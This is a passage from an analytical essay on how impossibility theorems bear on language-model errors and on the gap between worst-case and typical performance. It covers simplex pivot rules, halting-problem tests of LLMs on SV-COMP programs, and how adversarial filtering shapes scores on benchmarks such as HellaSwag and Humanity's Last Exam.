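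The paper presents this as support for its theory, on the grounds that the list doubles with each extra letter and must eventually exceed what a model can compute. But at length 7 the list has only 128 strings, or 896 characters, which is much less than these models could write in one reply. The researchers found the early failures surprising. The prompt also told the models not to respond with a script, although a few lines of code would have solved the task. The experiment measured how carefully these models could write out a long list without using code.

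The second experiment has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues prove that for any model there is an ordering of strings that it cannot learn. They construct it the way Legg constructs his sequence, by checking at each stage how the model ranks two new strings and placing them the other way round. But in the experiment they used the normal order of binary numbers, written with b for 0, a for 1 and a dollar sign for "less than". All five models failed, but no proof shows that a model can't learn this order.

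The pass mark was also strict. A model had to judge all ten statements in a set correctly in at least one of three runs. In one of the two versions of the task, it could also pass by answering "unknown" to all ten. A model that judged each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right in about 11% of runs and would have no perfect run out of three about 71% of the time. The published ticks and crosses don't distinguish such a model from one that was guessing.

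A third test shows that these models, all long since superseded, failed even at tasks well within the limits set by the theory. They had to return the first, second or fifth character of a string, which Xu and colleagues classify as a function that some language models can learn perfectly. Every model returned the first character, but none reliably returned the fifth when the string was 256 characters or longer.

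### Infinitely many errors with a small total probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility result and strengthen it. They prove that a single truth function exists on which every computable language model is wrong infinitely often. That function can't be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model with no errors. But they also prove that enough good training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small.

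The two results look contradictory, but one counts inputs and the other weighs them by how often they occur. Suppose that users send input 0 with probability 1/2, input 1 with probability 1/4, input 2 with probability 1/8, and in general input i with probability 2^−(i+1). These probabilities add up to 1. Now take a system that is right on inputs 0 to 19 and wrong on every input from number 20 onwards. It makes errors on infinitely many inputs, and their total probability is

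1/2²¹ + 1/2²² + 1/2²³ + … = 1/2²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

System 20 in Theorem 2 has exactly this pattern of guaranteed errors. System 0, in the same construction, is wrong on every input. Both satisfy the theorem, so a reader who knows only that a system errs on infinitely many inputs cannot infer its error rate, which could be one in a million or 100%.

A probabilistic version of the diagonal proof gives a lower limit on a model's chance of error, but the limit is too small to be useful. Shi and colleagues count a model's most probable answer to the chosen input as wrong and every other answer as right. The model's chance of error on that input is then at least one divided by the number of possible answers. With a million possible answers, the proof guarantees only a one-in-a-million chance of error, and only on that input. They describe their result as a worst-case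 one that holds for any distribution of inputs. A useful lower limit on the rate of error needs a different kind of argument, such as one by Kalai and Vempala (2024) that Xu and colleagues mention, which applies to models whose probabilities match how often things are true.

The positive theorem of Suzuki and colleagues assumes that training inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. It also assumes that every training answer is acceptable, although they say it would essentially be enough if the most frequent answer to each input were. There must also be enough examples. Calculating how many in advance requires known limits on input length, for example that at least 99% of inputs have no more than 200 characters, with similar limits for shares closer to 100%. Without these limits, the error still falls towards zero as data accumulates,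 but nobody can say beforehand how much data a given target error requires. The theorem makes no assumptions about grammar, meaning or the nature of the truth.

It can do without them because the learner in the proof only memorises. It stores every training question with its answer, repeats the answer when the question comes up again, and returns a blank for anything new. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question that users send. This is like Kevin identifying only vases he has already seen with their labels, so the proof does not show whether a model can handle a question it has not seen.

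The main difficulty is the amount of data. The bound Suzuki and colleagues derive grows exponentially with input length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and "What is the capital of France?" is already longer than that. Xu and colleagues put the usual training corpus at trillions of word fragments, roughly 10¹² or 10¹³. A better algorithm cannot avoid the problem in general, because when the amount of data is below a similar threshold, every training method has an expected error of at least one half on some combination of truth function and input distribution.

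Suzuki and colleagues do not take this to mean that real models need so much data. Most strings of 20 characters are gibberish that nobody types, and the answers to different questions are related. A model can use those relations, but the theorem must also cover the case where there are none. They conclude that a realistic guarantee would need assumptions about natural language, which are hard to state mathematically.

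They also conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is to blame, not the diagonal argument. They are right that the diagonal argument does not explain the errors people see. But their theorem may require more data than anyone could ever collect, so it gives no reason to expect that developers can bring a real model's error rate close to zero.

Whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues appeal to Claude Shannon's theory of data compression, which lets engineers ignore a huge number of possible messages because their combined probability is tiny. The comparison is fair for a service whose mistakes do little harm. But a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day with an error rate of one in a million would still make about a thousand errors daily, and some might concern the dose of a medicine.

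Averages are also less reassuring when an opponent chooses the input, because someone who finds an improbable input on which a system fails can send it repeatedly. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, say that safety research looks for guarantees against an ideal adversary, and they conclude that results of the diagonal type "deny 100%-guarantees for security". In practice, this counts against any claim that a general-purpose system can never go wrong. They also warn that some impossibility theorems are too specific to apply widely or depend on unstated assumptions.

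### The older dispute about minds and machines

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. One of the objections he considered was "mathematical". Theorems by Kurt Gödel, Turing himself and others imply that for any digital computer, however large its memory, there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. One can produce such a question by describing a machine suitably related to the computer and asking how that machine will behave. According to the objection, human minds have no such limitation.

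Turing replied that people had asserted this last step without proof. He granted that catching a machine in an error makes us feel superior, but he thought we should not make too much of it, since we often give wrong answers ourselves. Outdoing one machine also doesn't make a person superior to all machines, since another machine may be cleverer than that person. The two digit-predicting programs are a simple example, since each succeeds where the other always fails and neither is better overall.

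In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine is equivalent to a mind. Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules that never proves a contradiction) is incomplete if it is strong enough for simple arithmetic. His proof constructs a formula that in effect means "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, it would be proving something false. A system free of such errors therefore cannot prove the formula, which makes the formula true. Lucas argued that a machine amounts to a formal system and cannot prove its own Gödel formula, while a human being can see that the formula is true, and that this argument can be repeated for every machine.

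Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, explained why he used Gödel's theorem rather than Turing's, which is easier to prove and applies directly to computers. Turing's theorem only identifies something machines cannot do, whereas Gödel's also shows that the unprovable formula is true. Lucas needed that second part to claim that people can do what the machine can't.

The claim depends on a person knowing that the system is consistent. Gödel's proof shows only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel formula is true, and a machine that uses the system can prove that too. It's hard to see how anyone could know that a system complicated enough to represent a human mind is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists consistency first among the objections.

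In *Satan stultified* (2003), his reply to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, Lucas agreed that the argument needs philosophical premises to reach a philosophical conclusion. Another critic, Hutton, argued on statistical grounds that we are not entitled to assert our own consistency. Lucas (2003), in *This Gödel is killing me*, answered "Maybe not", but rejected Hutton's reasons. Krajewski (2020), who criticises the whole line of argument, thinks Gödel's theorems do imply that we cannot prove our own consistency.

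The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In his later version, a mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all her mathematical reasoning. Because she trusts that reasoning, she also trusts F′, the larger system formed by adding this supposition to F. She therefore accepts the Gödel formula of F′ as true. But F′ cannot prove that formula, even though it ought to contain everything she could conclude. Penrose infers that the supposition was false.

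Krajewski maintains that Penrose relies on an additional, unstated premise. *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, published on the website Reducing Suffering, disputes the step where the mathematician "sees" that the formula is true. A believer in mechanism can say that whatever happens in her brain at that moment is a process that a formal system could model, and that this process need not resemble a proof of the formula. A computer could likewise arrive at the statement by a rule of thumb that is usually right. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, and neither people nor language models restrict themselves to statements they can prove.

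The philosopher C. H. Whiteley had already given the shortest reply in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). He did not defend mechanism, but he doubted that what looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the issue. He asked readers to consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, because he is asserting that he cannot consistently do so. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction.

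Shi and colleagues give a modern equivalent for language models, the request to "generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating". No model can do this, and neither can any person given the same request.

Whiteley's sentence defeats Lucas because it was designed to, just as 101010… was designed to defeat the majority predictor. A program that only prints the sentence outputs a truth that Lucas cannot consistently assert, but nobody would conclude that the program has the better mind. The diagonal argument applies to people too if human thought is computable. If it isn't, the argument doesn't apply to them, but that alone would not make them right more often than a machine.

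## Hardest possible inputs and the inputs that occur

Computer scientists distinguish worst-case performance, which is how a method does on the hardest possible input, from average-case performance, which is how it does over inputs weighted by how often they occur. The diagonal proofs concern worst-case performance. The two can differ greatly, and the best-studied example is the simplex method for linear programming, which industry has used since the 1940s.

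### An easy problem that takes one method 36 years

A linear program is the problem of maximising a total, such as a factory's profit, under straight-line constraints, such as limits on labour, steel and storage. The permitted combinations form a solid with flat faces, and if there is a best value, it occurs at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along an edge to a better one, repeating this until no neighbouring corner is better. If several neighbours are better, a "pivot rule" determines which one comes next.

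In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published linear programs on which this walk is disastrously long. *Klee-Minty's LP and Upper Bounds for Dantzig's Simplex Method* (2011) gives a simple variant. With two variables, neither of which may be negative, the task is to maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to

x₁ ≤ 1 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3.

The corners are (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,3), with totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Dantzig's rule picks the variable that raises the total fastest. If it breaks the tie at the start in favour of x₁, it takes three steps and visits all four corners in that order. With m variables it takes 2^m − 1 steps. At a million steps a second, a problem with 50 variables would take about 36 years.

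But the best corner, (0,3), is next to the starting corner, and raising x₂ first would have reached it in one step. *U-Examples* (Hosseini, 2026), a survey of such constructions, concludes that the Klee–Minty cube is not a hard linear program, because the difficulty comes only from the rule. On a five-variable version, Dantzig's rule takes 31 steps, and 15 of them lead away from the answer. A rule that picks at random among the improving edges does far better. Its expected number of steps on these cubes grows no faster than the square of the number of variables, according to *Estimating the number of nodes and paths in a DAG* (2026).

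Switching rules does not fully solve the problem, because researchers have built a bad case for almost every deterministic rule they have analysed. In 1980 Zadeh proposed a rule meant to avoid such cases. *Is Zadeh's Least-Entered Pivot Rule Exponential?* (2025) recounts that he offered $1,000 for a family of linear programs on which it was slow. Hosseini lists published constructions of such families, although the 2025 paper's title is still phrased as a question. Nobody knows whether any pivot rule is fast on every linear program.

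### Why the simplex method is fast anyway

People still use the simplex method. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice its number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. In the 1970s and 1980s, mathematicians proved that versions of the method are fast on average over random linear programs. These proofs only partly explain the method's speed in practice, because random linear programs look very little like the ones a factory needs to solve.

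Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, complained that worst-case analysis judges a method "under the most contrived circumstances", and proposed a measure between the two. Let C(x) be the number of steps the method takes on input x. For inputs of a given size, the three measures are:

- Worst case: the maximum of C(x) over all x.
- Average case: the expected value of C(x) when x comes from a chosen distribution.
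- Smoothed: the maximum, over all x, of the expected value of C(x + noise).

In the smoothed measure, an opponent picks the worst program they can find, and then every number in it is changed by small random noise, whose standard deviation σ is relative to the size of the numbers. This is the worst case when σ is near zero and an average over random programs when σ is very large. A shorter overview with the same title, *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, describes the measure as the height of the highest peak that remains after slightly blurring a plot of the running time of every input.

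Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed number of steps is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ, rather than exponential like 2^m. The slow programs are therefore isolated, and hitting one would take bad luck. Bach and Huiberts later proved an upper bound proportional to 1/√σ, so making the noise a hundred times smaller raises the bound only tenfold.

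The theorem is sound, but it's less clear that it describes real linear programs. Bach and colleagues point out that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in a typical practical program are non-zero, while the theorem's noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise changes only the non-zero entries, one well-known pivot rule can still take exponentially many steps on a Klee–Minty cube. Real data also aren't always noisy in the way the theory assumes. In one standard test problem, independent changes of 0.1% to the entries of one constraint make the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average.

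For their alternative, they read the source code of two solvers and the manuals of two others, and talked to developers. They found that modern solvers add small random amounts to the constraint limits or the objective, within the error the solvers already tolerate (commonly about one part in a million). Using this built-in noise, and assumptions about scaling that they checked against collections of benchmark problems, they proved a polynomial limit without altering the non-zero pattern. They still had to assume exact arithmetic and a particular pivot rule. But their result is better evidence about ordinary use than Spielman and Teng's theorem, because one can look up or measure most of what it assumes.

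Noise doesn't make every method fast, either. Hosseini cites an exponential lower bound for branch-and-bound, a standard technique for problems with whole-number variables, that still holds when the data are perturbed at random.

### Almost all programs, in one kind of machine

Turing proved that no program solves the halting problem for every input, but his proof does not rule out a program that solves it for nearly all inputs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) found such a program for a common type of Turing machine in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*.

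The machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape, one cell at a time. Its program has n states, and each state holds two instructions, one for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. An instruction specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next, or that the machine should halt. The tape has a left edge, where the machine starts. If the machine tries to move left from the edge, it falls off and the computation ends, but this does not count as halting.

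Hamkins and Miasnikov's procedure runs a program for at most n steps and checks whether it halts or falls off the edge of its tape before it repeats a state. As n grows, the share of n-state programs that this settles approaches 100%. This is because a large program chosen at random rarely returns to an earlier state in its first few steps, and each new state is equally likely to send the machine left or right. Its path is therefore a random walk, which on a tape with one edge is certain to fall off eventually. For very large n, about half of all programs fall off on the first step and 69% within five steps, though reaching 99% takes roughly 6,400 steps.

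The procedure succeeds because almost every program crashes by running off the edge of the tape before doing anything interesting. A tape infinite in both directions has no edge, so the proof fails. For that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov could settle only the programs that contain no instruction to halt, which are about 13.5% (1/e²) of the total. They left open whether a better procedure exists and called the result's dependence on the model unsatisfactory.

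*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) uses the term "almost decidable" for problems whose undecidable part can be confined to a negligible share of cases. That share depends on how the cases are numbered, and Hamkins and Miasnikov show that any undecidable problem can be renumbered to make its difficult cases as rare as one likes. They also give a more familiar example. If every piece of text counted as a C++ program, almost all C++ programs would be trivial, because syntax errors would stop them from running. Programmers can't use either result to predict how often a checker will work on their code, because they don't choose their programs at random from all possible ones.

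### Language models and 2,328 C programs

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 2,328 C programs collected for the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, an annual competition for software that checks other software. Some are synthetic and some come from real code. About 66% stop on every input, and the rest can run forever on at least one.

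A model had to say whether each program always stops, or answer "unknown". If it said that the program could run forever, it also had to supply a "witness", a graph of the steps that form the endless loop, which a separate program then checked. The competition's scoring is deliberately lopsided:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says the program always stops | +2 |
| Correctly says it can run forever, with a valid witness | +1 |
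| Correctly says it can run forever, with an invalid witness | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 |
| Wrongly says it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly says it always stops | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "always stops" gains points on average only if the model is more than 94% (32/34) sure. A system that always gave this answer would be right on two-thirds of programs and would lose an average of nearly ten points per program, before the competition's weighting of categories.

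Sultan and colleagues generated 20 answers per program and scored the models both on a single drawn answer and on a draw of ten. For the draw of ten, they counted a verdict only if all the answers that gave a verdict agreed, and otherwise recorded "unknown". The highest possible score was 4,079.

| System | Single answer | Ten answers that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (conventional tool) | 3,685 | – |
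| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (conventional tool) | 3,334 | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE (conventional tool) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trail only PROTON, the tool that won the competition, when each model gives ten answers, but they also fall behind UAutomizer when each gives only one. Qwen's score rises by more than 2,600 points when disagreement among its answers counts as "unknown". For a user, how answers are elicited matters almost as much as the choice of model. The comparison with the tools is only approximate, because the models did not run under competition conditions and used different computing resources.

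The models' proofs were much less reliable than their verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, the graph it gave as proof, called a witness, was valid only 41.4% of the time. Claude's rate was 40.7%. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so its invalid witnesses had the wrong content. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers used only one checker, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers approves it.

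They also tried a simpler kind of proof, in which the model states which inputs make the program run forever. On 40 short programs, Claude's first attempt was right 87% of the time in this format and 80% of the time with the graph. The awkward graph format therefore lowered its accuracy somewhat, but most of its graphs for short programs were still valid.

Every model scored lower on longer programs. The programs where GPT-5 missed an endless loop averaged about 13,500 tokens (word fragments), compared with 4,400 for those it correctly said would stop. Sultan and colleagues don't claim that length itself causes the lower scores. GPT-5 made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion, but failed on 15% of one group of programs that run several threads at once.

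The programs are public, so the models may have memorised the answers. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the models so often gave a correct verdict with an invalid proof. But a model that had memorised only the published verdicts would do the same, so this is weak evidence. Their better evidence is that the models also did well in the new format, for which no answers existed online, and that renaming functions and variables did not hurt performance on a related test.

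Undecidability is a poor guide to which tasks are hard for these models. Sultan and colleagues note that language models have done worse than conventional solvers on some logic and planning problems that are decidable. They suggest that the benchmarks may be part of the reason, because many of those problems were generated artificially, whereas SV-COMP's came from people who work on verification. The SV-COMP scores don't give an error rate for a company's own software, which may be far longer than the benchmark programs, and the researchers say that the models must ultimately be tested in use on real codebases. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, so later models may score higher.

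### Whether human-like intelligence is too hard to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of theorem to support a much broader claim. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they argue that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI built in the short run is therefore at best a decoy.

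They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. She has to use these to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. They argue that if she can't clear even this low bar in a reasonable time, real engineers with messier data should have no hope of building a human-like system.

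The proof links Ingenia's task to a problem known to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and must determine whether a short program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any examples, she could run it on these and see whether it beat chance, which would solve the intractable problem. So no such method exists, given the standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

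Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the words "on any examples". The claim is about examples of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any source of examples that a program can quickly generate. Human behaviour is far more regular than such sources have to be. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn from human examples and still fail on the artificial ones in the proof.

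Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human-like intelligence" with "recognising the images in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that this task is intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Guerzhoy asks anyone who wants to repair the proof for an unlearnable part of human behaviour that is interesting in its own right. Nobody has supplied one. People can carry out algorithms whose output is impossible to predict from examples, such as encrypting a message with a secret random key, but a system doesn't need to guess secret keys to be human-like. Guerzhoy also says he has not shown human behaviour to be learnable.

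I think this reply succeeds.

The theorem shows that for every learning method there is some source of examples that method can't learn from. Drawing conclusions about human behaviour from this result requires evidence about human behaviour. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, gives the result with the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and the dispute is about which assumptions hold.

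### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, cover the extreme case in which every possible problem is equally likely. In that case, according to Brcic and Yampolskiy, all learning algorithms perform equally.

Suppose there are four inputs, each with the answer 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible sets of answers. A learner sees the first three answers and predicts the fourth. If the first three are all 1, two of the 16 sets fit, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. The same is true of any other three answers. Any prediction is therefore right in half of the cases, so across all 16 sets, a learner that continues the pattern does no better than one that always predicts the opposite.

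In practice, the first learner usually does better because the world has patterns. Guerzhoy makes the same point about image recognition, where the networks that succeeded had a structure that suits natural images. Such built-in leanings are called inductive biases, and they help only if they match the problems that occur. A theorem about all possible inputs therefore can't predict performance in use without a description of the inputs people send. Results based on Klee–Minty cubes, random Turing machines and arbitrary sources of examples all lack that description.

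### When the worst case is the one that counts

An opponent who picks the input can choose one that rarely occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a website uses Dantzig's rule to solve linear programs that anyone can submit. Ordinary customers may never notice a problem, but a hostile user can submit a 50-variable Klee–Minty cube and occupy a processor for decades. Similarly, people have beaten Go programs far stronger than themselves by steering them into positions that seldom arise in normal play.

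If the attacker's numbers arrive exactly as sent, Spielman and Teng's noise doesn't help the website, but noise that the solver adds afterwards does, because the attacker can't know it in advance. The guarantee that Bach and colleagues proved also covers hostile programs, if the programs meet its scaling assumptions and the solver works as modelled.

A company that runs strangers' code has a similar problem, because an attacker might be able to rewrite a program until the model wrongly says that it will stop. A model's score on SV-COMP gives little assurance against this, and Sultan and colleagues left tests of such rewriting to future work. The usual defence is to cut off every program after a fixed time, which avoids the halting problem. This also stops some legitimate programs that would have finished, but that may be acceptable.

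Rare failures can matter even when nobody is trying to cause them, if the harm is great enough. In the single-author preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) borrows a rule from risk analysis that the acceptable frequency of an accident falls at least in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that kills 1,000 people must then be at least 1,000 times rarer than one that kills a single person. Yao goes further and counts a system as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any possible input.

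That standard is reasonable for some systems, but Yao's conclusion that machine learning can't meet it relies partly on a proof that checking a system's safety is intractable in general. This is another worst-case result, over systems instead of inputs. It means that no fast method is likely to work for every system, but a particular system may still be checkable, especially if it was designed to be easy to check.

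## Tasks kept because systems fail them

Many benchmark makers collect candidate questions, run existing systems on them, and keep the ones the systems get wrong. This is called adversarial filtering, and it means that a low score is partly a result of how the makers chose the questions.

### Two early filtered benchmarks

*SWAG* (2018), a test of common sense, introduced adversarial filtering. A system saw a video caption and had to choose what happened next from four candidates. One was the real next caption. A language model wrote the other three, and *SWAG* kept only those that simple classifiers could not tell from real captions. People got 88% right and the best systems of the time got under 60%, but BERT soon reached 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) then showed BERT the four endings without the first caption. BERT still got 74.8% right, when guessing would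 give 25%, so it must have relied largely on differences in style between real and generated endings.

HellaSwag was their replacement for SWAG, and they built it with stronger models:

1. The researchers took a passage and its real continuation from video captions or from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.
2. GPT, the first OpenAI model of that name, wrote many false continuations.
3. The researchers trained BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, on part of the data to tell real continuations from false ones.
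4. In the rest of the data, they replaced the false continuations that BERT-Large spotted easily with others from GPT.
5. They divided the data afresh and repeated steps 3 and 4 until BERT-Large's accuracy stopped falling.
6. Paid workers chose the likeliest of six continuations, and the researchers replaced false ones that the workers found realistic.

One of the surviving false continuations advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People got 95.6% of the final questions right, and BERT-Large got 47.3%.

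BERT-Large's score depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. In a trial on the WikiHow questions, before workers had checked them, it scored about 40% when it had done the filtering itself and 63% when the smaller BERT-Base had done it.

For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Yixin Nie and colleagues had people write natural language inference examples intended to make a model fail. The writers learned immediately whether the model had got each example right, and they had an incentive to fool it. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a new model and set aside a new test set. The writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large, a stronger related model, in the other two.

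### How Humanity's Last Exam got its low scores

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to expert knowledge. Contributors had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it, and text-only questions also had to be tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to fail a question with a short exact answer, but one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of options.

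The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped narrow those 13,000 down to a public set of 2,500 questions and a private set, which the organisers use to check whether models have been fitted to the public one.

When Humanity's Last Exam launched, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say these low scores are "partially by design". The scores are above zero because a model's answers vary from run to run, so a model may correctly answer a question it got wrong during screening. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

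An invented example shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose a model always gets 60% of the candidate questions right, gets another 20% right one time in five, and never gets the remaining 20% right. It scores 64% on all the candidates. If the makers discard every question it answers correctly on one run, 36% of the candidates remain, and the same model gets about 9% of those right on a second run.

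Selection also exaggerates later progress. If a new model answered every candidate correctly, it would beat the old one by 36 points on the full collection but by 91 points on the filtered test.

Scores on the real exam rose quickly. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* (전, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, reported the Center for AI Safety's latest results in January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro led with 38.3%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 29.9% and Opus 4.5 with 25.8%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) put the highest score as of 12 February at 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think, and human experts at around 90% in their own fields. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists the exam among its "legacy" tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses a set called HLE-Diamond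 in its main index.

A rise of 40 points is far more than run-to-run variation could produce. The later models can answer many questions that the earlier ones got wrong, although some of the public questions may since have entered their training data. Phan and colleagues say that a very high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently.

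### Whether the filter penalises its own model

If a test contains only questions that one model got wrong, that model starts at a disadvantage. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this with 18 language models and four existing datasets. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right. Then they tested all 18 models on the remaining questions, and repeated the process with each model as the filter.

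Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. But almost every model ranked several places lower on tests it had filtered, and none ranked higher. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. The hand-written questions of Adversarial NLI had a similar effect. On the two rounds written against RoBERTa-Large, most models did no better than chance, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse, which usually happens only when questions are chosen because the model got them wrong.

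HellaSwag seems to be an exception, because it used BERT-Large as its filter and BERT-Large still came first, with GPT second at 41.7%. BERT-Large probably stayed first because it was well ahead of the other models available in 2019 and could lose a lot of accuracy without being overtaken. Phang's collection included many models of similar strength, so a small handicap was enough to change the ranking.

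The launch results of Humanity's Last Exam have the same weakness. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%, but o1 had helped to screen the questions and o3-mini had not. The gap may reflect both ability and screening, and the scores alone can't separate the two. The organisers screened the questions with models from three companies, so the disadvantage did not fall on a single developer. Phang and colleagues suggest using several filters for this reason, and advise against judging a test's difficulty by the scores of the models that filtered it.

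The argument for filtering is that unfiltered tests stop being informative. By early 2025 the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, which left little room to tell them apart. Humanity's Last Exam still distinguished between leading models a year later. It has 2,500 questions, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about one point, and Gemini 3 Pro's 8-point lead over GPT-5.2 was too large to be explained by which questions happened to be included.

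Too much filtering can also erase the differences between models that it was meant to preserve. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After Phang and colleagues filtered it with the strongest model, nearly all scored between 35% and 45%, and none scored higher. Guessing would give 33%, and the scores were so close that a few lucky answers could change the models' order.

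Samuel Bowman and George Dahl agree in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that the old benchmarks had become inadequate, but they would rather repair them directly. They want benchmarks to cover the full range of relevant language, have consistent labels, include enough questions to detect real differences between systems, and discourage the use of systems with harmful biases. Filtering works against the first aim because it removes whatever the filter model already does well, so a later model could lose one of those abilities without any effect on its score.

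### Why broken questions survive

Filtering also selects for mistakes in the questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets marked wrong, and the question looks hard. Let b be the share of candidate questions that are broken, and f the share of sound questions that the models fail. If the models fail every broken question, then

share of broken questions in the kept set = b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × f).

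Suppose 5 of every 100 candidate questions are broken, and the models fail all 5. If the models also fail 20% of the sound questions, the makers keep 19 sound questions along with the 5 broken ones, and 21% of the test is broken. If better models fail only 2% of the sound questions, the makers keep an average of 1.9 of them, and 72% of the test is broken. The share rises even though the contributors are no more careless, because the filter removes more of the sound questions as models improve.

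If human reviewers catch half of the broken questions and discard no sound ones, the two shares fall only to 12% and 57%. The real shares could be somewhat lower, because the calculation leaves out broken questions that models pass by giving the same wrong answer as the key.

Phang and colleagues found that in two of their datasets, where five people had labelled each question, the stronger the filter model was, the less those people agreed about the questions that remained. People may disagree because a question is ambiguous or just difficult, so disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong. But simple accuracy counts only the majority's label as correct, so a model loses a point for choosing the minority's.

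In HellaSwag, people initially got only 60% of the filtered video-caption questions right, because many of the supposedly wrong endings were believable. Replacing those endings raised human accuracy to 94%, and BERT-Large's score rose too. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that HellaSwag still contains grammatical errors, nonsensical text and questions whose answers can be inferred without reading the passage.

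### What auditors found

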